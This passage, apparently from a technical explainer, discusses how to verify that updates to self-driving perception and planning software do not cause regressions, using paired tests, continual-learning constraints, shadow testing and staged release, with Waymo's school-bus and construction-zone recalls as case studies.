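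Joint training is not a complete safeguard, however. On KITTI, a jointly trained detector did slightly worse on the original classes than one trained on those classes alone. Average precision fell from 66.5 to 63.6 for pedestrians and from 88.0 to 85.0 for cyclists. A steady average can also hide negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. For driving planners, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) report in *ContinualDrive* that even training on all the update data at once did not beat the planner already in use.

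Retraining also requires complete labels. If a company adds scooters as a class, its old recordings may contain thousands of scooters without boxes, and joint training would treat them as background. Annotators would have to label the scooters in the old frames, or a detector trained on the new frames could propose boxes for people to check.

When full retraining is too slow, replay is a sensible compromise. A company with a million old frames and 50,000 new ones would process 1.05 million frames in each pass of full retraining. If it replayed 10% of the old frames, it would process 150,000, about a seventh as many. In the *RICO* test with 15 kinds of image, replaying 10% of the old data came within a point of joint training. Developers of driving software might choose the replayed frames less evenly, keeping every frame that shows a wheelchair user and fewer of those that show only parked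 cars.

The other methods are needed mainly when the old data are unavailable. A supplier may have to delete recordings for privacy reasons, or a carmaker may buy a trained detector without its training data. Vision-language models are the most common case, because a driving company that starts from another organization's model rarely has the images and text that model was trained on. The company can still keep a frozen copy of the original for distillation, or replay general images that it chooses, but it can't repeat the original training with driving data added.

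## How to show that an update has not made perception worse

A retrained detector can find pedestrians that the old version missed and miss others that the old version found. Comparing the two versions' average scores on the same test set shows only the net effect of these changes, so a developer who relies on that comparison to decide whether to release the new version can overlook the new misses.

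### Fifty gains and thirty new misses

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians. The old detector misses 100 of them and the new one misses 80, but the old detector had found 30 of those 80:

| | New version finds | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old version misses | 50 | 50 |

The update therefore produced 50 gains and 30 negative flips.

A paired test, the exact McNemar test, checks whether the improvement could be luck. The 9,920 pedestrians on whom the versions agree don't help to decide which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 80 would be as likely to be a gain as a negative flip, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would happen about 3% of the time. If the developer ignored the pairing and compared miss rates of 1% and 0.8% as though they came from two separate groups of pedestrians, this probability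 would be about 13%.

Several frames of the same pedestrian are not independent trials, a problem that also affects the rule of three. A cautious developer would therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole drives rather than individual frames.

The result is fairly good evidence that the new detector finds more pedestrians overall. It doesn't show who the 30 newly missed people are. Suppose 200 of the pedestrians use wheelchairs:

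| | Old version misses | New version misses | Gains | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users (200) | 4 | 16 | 1 | 13 |
| Everyone else (9,800) | 96 | 64 | 49 | 17 |

The miss rate for wheelchair users rose from 2% to 8%, although the overall rate fell. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 13 to 1 only about 0.2% of the time. A developer who checks 20 groups should expect one to fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, so a common precaution is to divide 5% by 20 and use 0.25% as the threshold. The 0.2% here is below that threshold.

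Losses are harder to detect in smaller groups. Five negative flips and no gains would still happen by chance about 6% of the time, so the usual test would not count the result as significant. Equal numbers of gains and negative flips do not prove that nothing changed, either. With three of each among 500 children in the test set, the best estimate is no change, but the miss rate could have risen by almost one percentage point. For each group that matters, developers should decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, then release the update only if the data rule out a larger one.

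Developers can also look at the 30 recordings to judge how dangerous each new miss would be. Some of the flips may not come from the new training data, because training the same network twice from different random starting points also produces two versions that disagree. Developers can measure this background rate by counting the disagreements between two such versions.

### Protecting old abilities during training

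Developers can also build the comparison into training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety*, define an update as developmentally safe if the expected loss does not rise on any protected task. Most continual-learning methods accept a small loss on one old task for a larger gain elsewhere. This definition does not. Training should find parameters w that

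minimise the loss on the target task, subject to Lₖ(w) − Lₖ(w_old) ≤ 0 for every protected task k.

Here Lₖ is the average loss on stored examples of task k, and w_old is the old network. In practice, the software adds a penalty to the target loss for each protected task that has got worse:

(β/2m) × Σₖ max(0, Lₖ(w) − Lₖ(w_old))²

Here, m is the number of protected tasks, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an update for fog raises the loss on rainy images by 0.02 and on snowy images by 0.01, the next training step gives twice as much weight to correcting rain as to correcting snow. It gives no weight to conditions where the loss has not risen. Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to important parameters, whereas this penalty allows them to change as long as performance on old data does not get worse. Developers must therefore keep plenty of old data.

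Li, Yu and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, using driving images from BDD100K. The network had to name the weather or the type of place in each image. In one experiment the target was fog and the other five weather conditions were protected. They trained five times with each amount of stored data:

| Stored images per protected task | Runs that kept accuracy on all five protected tasks | Accuracy on fog |
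|---|---|---|
| Before the update | – | 39.5% |
| 100 | 0 of 5 | 57.2% |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 | 49.3% |
| 2,000 | 5 of 5 | 43.3% |
| 4,000 | 5 of 5 | 42.8% |

Storing more data protected the old abilities better but removed most of the improvement in fog. With 4,000 images stored per task, accuracy in fog rose by only 3.3 points, which is about as much as it varied between runs. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 43 foggy images. If the test set was that size, the updated model got one or two more images right than before.

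Results were much better for tunnels than for fog. Accuracy on tunnels rose from 10.6% to 87.2% with 4,000 stored images per task, and all five runs kept their accuracy on the four protected types of place. The old network had never trained on BDD100K's tunnel images, and tunnels look unlike most other places, so learning them may have conflicted less with what the network had already learned. Fog, by contrast, is easy to confuse with overcast or snowy weather.

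The comparison methods, several of them well-known continual-learning techniques, almost never preserved every protected ability. One did so in up to three of five runs for fog, but didn't improve performance on fog. Giving every protected task the same fixed weight didn't work either. In a test on 365 kinds of scene, where the network had to improve on dressing rooms, even with a fixed weight of 10,000 it got worse on around 30 protected classes and did not improve on dressing rooms.

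### How strong the guarantee is

The stored images are only a sample, so a network could do as well as before on all of them and still do worse on the road. Li, Yu and colleagues prove a limit on this error. One part of it depends on the number of protected tasks m, the number of stored images per task n, and the accepted probability δ that the limit fails. For the fog experiment, with δ set at 5%, that part is

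2 × √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n) = 2 × √(ln 200 / 8,000) ≈ 0.051.

Accuracy on a protected task could therefore be about five percentage points lower than its measured value on the stored images. The measured margins are far smaller than that. In the fog experiment, the protected condition that improved least gained 0.6 points on average on the test images. The margin was 0.5 points when the target was overcast weather and 1.9 points when it was tunnels, where the sampling term is 0.050 because there are four protected tasks. Reducing the sampling term to the 0.6-point margin for fog would take about 285,000 stored images per task.

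The full bound is weaker still. Its second term, for the complexity of the network, depends on a constant that nobody has calculated for CLIP. The bound also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but the training used cross-entropy, which can exceed 1.

A paired test on fresh images bounds the change in accuracy much more tightly, because it has to hold only for the finished network, not for every network that training might have produced. If the old and new versions differ on 80 of 4,000 fresh images, with 40 gains and 40 negative flips, the estimated change in accuracy is zero, give or take about 0.4 percentage points. The constraint is therefore best regarded as a way to produce a promising update, which developers then have to test on data they kept out of training.

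Even a perfectly enforced constraint would allow negative flips within a protected task. If "pedestrians at night" is one task, the new version can newly miss 30 people at bus stops as long as it newly detects 30 elsewhere. Small losses can also add up over several releases. When Li, Yu and colleagues updated a network first for overcast weather and then for fog, the second update slightly reduced its accuracy on snow. Ten updates that each lowered accuracy by 0.3 points would lower it by three, yet each might pass a comparison with the previous version. Developers can guard against this by also comparing each new release with a fixed older version.

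The experiments also involved labelling whole images. Li, Yu and colleagues expect the method to extend to object detection but did not try it. A detector would need separate protected tasks for groups such as children close to the car and cyclists at night, each with thousands of labelled examples. Rare groups most need protection but have the fewest examples. Fog had too few, so the researchers left it out of the protected conditions when they updated the network for overcast weather.

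### What an update did to two planners

The most thorough study of whether updates beat the version already in use concerns planners, not perception. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave two planners correct lists of surrounding objects from real drives, so none of the failures came from a detector. They updated each planner on seven groups of scenarios in turn, such as following another car or waiting for pedestrians. The four kinds of update were full fine-tuning, adapters alone, adapters with replay, and adapters with a method that steers training away from directions important for earlier groups. They ran each kind of update on each planner three times, twice in one order with different random seeds and once in reverse order, for a total of 24 core runs.

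Whether an update passes can depend on four choices, one of which is whether the planner's output controls the simulated car. In tests on recorded drives, where the planner has no control, the final version of a planner called PlanTF had a smaller path error than the original in 6 of 12 runs. When the planner controlled the car, the final version scored lower than the original in all 12. A developer who judged releases on path error alone would have approved half of these worse versions.

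The measured loss also depends on which earlier version the updated network is compared with. Researchers usually measure forgetting against the network as it was just after learning a task. By that measure, PlanTF's driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by −0.007 on average, far too little to distinguish from zero. Compared with the original version, the score had fallen by 0.135. Nearly all of that drop was present as soon as PlanTF had trained on each group, so the usual measure did not include it.

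The other two choices are whether to judge the intermediate versions as well as the final one, and what order to apply the updates in. When the second planner, Diffusion Planner, learned the "stationary" group last, using adapters alone, its score fell from 0.823 to 0.318. When it learned that group first, later updates recovered most of the loss and the final score was 0.776. A company would have released the intermediate versions to its cars, so even if the score recovered three releases later, the cars would have driven with a worse planner until then.

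The results for one random seed and order also show how many scenarios changed from pass to fail. A pass required no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, the correct direction and a minimum of progress:

| Planner and update | Passed before, of 56 | Newly failed | Newly passed | Change in driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all parameters | 32 | 19 | 4 | −0.270 |
| PlanTF, adapters | 32 | 12 | 4 | −0.150 |
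| PlanTF, adapters and replay | 32 | 9 | 5 | −0.074 |
| PlanTF, adapters and steering | 32 | 9 | 3 | −0.122 |
| Diffusion Planner, all parameters | 48 | 14 | 3 | −0.286 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 48 | 28 | 2 | −0.505 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters and replay | 48 | 1 | 2 | +0.005 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters and steering | 48 | 1 | 3 | +0.009 |

No kind of update measurably improved on the original with the planner in control. Li, Mao and colleagues calculated 96 confidence intervals for the final versions, and none lay entirely above zero. They could have missed a real improvement, because a test on 56 scenarios can reliably detect only a change of about 0.14 to 0.17 in the driving score. The exact paired test is no more sensitive. For the PlanTF update with 12 new failures and 4 new passes, it gives a p-value of about 0.08, which would not count as significant. But on a larger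 set of 630 scenarios, all eight final versions in the table scored below the original, including the two with tiny gains in the table.

The study also measured the background rate of flips. Two PlanTF runs that differed only in random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. A typical PlanTF update changed the result in more than a quarter of the scenarios outside the group used for training, yet the overall pass rate moved by no more than six points.

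These results cover one training recipe and two planners, and the researchers trained the original PlanTF themselves, so it didn't come from a commercial fleet. The results don't show that perception updates usually fail. A detector update should still face the same comparisons, because average precision on recorded frames is the equivalent of path error, which was misleading for PlanTF. A new release also has to beat the version already in the cars.

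### Shadow testing and staged release

In shadow testing, a car runs the new version of the detector alongside the old one on the same sensor data, but only the old version influences the driving. Developers can therefore test the new version on real streets without its errors putting anyone at risk. The car needs enough computing power to run both, or the developer can run the new version later on recordings that the car sends back.

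Fleet data has no labels to show which version is right, but a paired comparison needs labels only where the versions differ. In the earlier example, annotators would have to check 80 pedestrians instead of 10,000 to find the 50 gains and 30 negative flips. They would also have to check boxes that only one version draws around something that isn't a pedestrian. They wouldn't find the 50 pedestrians that both versions miss. Those misses don't affect the comparison, but without them shadow testing can't show how safe either version is.

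Shadow testing is open-loop, so it can't show whether the new version's errors would lead to a crash. Closed-loop simulation can show this, subject to the doubts about simulated sensor data.

In a staged release, the new version runs in a few cars first, then in more as evidence accumulates. If something goes wrong, the developer can stop the release before the fault reaches most of the fleet. But a small first stage can easily miss rare faults. If a fault would appear twice a week across a whole fleet, it would appear only about once in ten weeks when 5% of the cars have the update. A two-week trial would then have only an 18% chance of revealing it. Developers can improve the odds by sending the first cars to places where risky situations are more common, such as past schools at the end of the school day.

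### Waymo's release process

Waymo uses the same twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, opens a new area or introduces a new vehicle. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the criteria together must show that the system meets its stated requirements, performs well where it will drive and deals with known risks. Waymo must also have monitoring in place to catch new risks. A steering committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision and compare the remaining risk with targets set beforehand. After the release, Waymo checks its predictions against the fleet's record.

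Waymo says that no single metric can determine whether a vehicle is ready, which fits the evidence from the planners. The announcement doesn't include a numerical limit for negative flips, or any limit on how much one ability may worsen if another improves, so an outsider can't tell from it whether an update like the one in the wheelchair example would pass.

### The school-bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until it has finished. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. The dates below come mainly from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

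| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a new driverless software release |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds; this is the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
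| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo traced the fault to an interaction between two parts of the software. A long-standing feature makes its cars move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release left this feature unchanged but altered how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting at a stopped school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

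According to the manufacturer, the cars had detected the buses, and perception was not the cause. The regulator published this explanation, but it is not an independent finding. It does fit the first known case, in which the car slowed for the bus before proceeding.

If the explanation is right, testing the detector alone would not have revealed the fault, however many school buses the test included. A closed-loop comparison with enough stopped school buses could have revealed it, because the previous release would have waited in scenes where the new one drove off. Perception updates carry the same risk, because a detector that reports objects slightly earlier, or with different confidence, could trigger an old planning rule in a situation where the rule had never applied before.

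Crash statistics would not have revealed the fault either, since Waymo reported no collisions from it. The company knew of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its investigation, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Citations undercount such events, because somebody has to see or film the car. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. This suggests that monitoring after release worked, but only after the release had reached most of the fleet.

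### Did the fix work?

Cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, with the latest occurring two days before its statement, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The latest case, on 12 January, was more complicated than the original fault. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

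The car had detected the bus, but the question suggests that the software had low confidence about what the object was or whether the signals were on. That would be a weakness in perception, unless the car routinely asks for confirmation. Either way, a person gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether an earlier Waymo recall had fixed the vehicles' school bus safety violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also try to determine what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency is keeping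 the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The fix may have worked even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next ten, 60% would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have dropped by 70%. To judge the fix, outsiders would need the number of incidents in each period, the miles driven near school buses, and the cause of each incident, since some of the later ones may have been unrelated to the fault that Waymo repaired.

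Waymo attributes the original fault behind the school-bus violations to prediction and planning, and the causes of the later incidents are still under investigation. Perception is therefore not known to be the cause of the violations.

Perception may have played a larger part in another recall, which Waymo filed in July 2026 after its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in six incidents. On one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covers systems produced from March 2022 onwards, so a recent update probably didn't introduce the fault.

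Waymo's remedy improves the recognition of construction zones, changes the priorities and slows the car when it may be in one. All the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. Sinkewicz reported that in November Waymo had to issue another recall over closed freeway lanes. A paired test on the April and May recordings could show how many closure signs and cones the June version recognises that the earlier one missed. Recordings of ordinary freeway driving could show whether the June version now detects construction zones where there are none.
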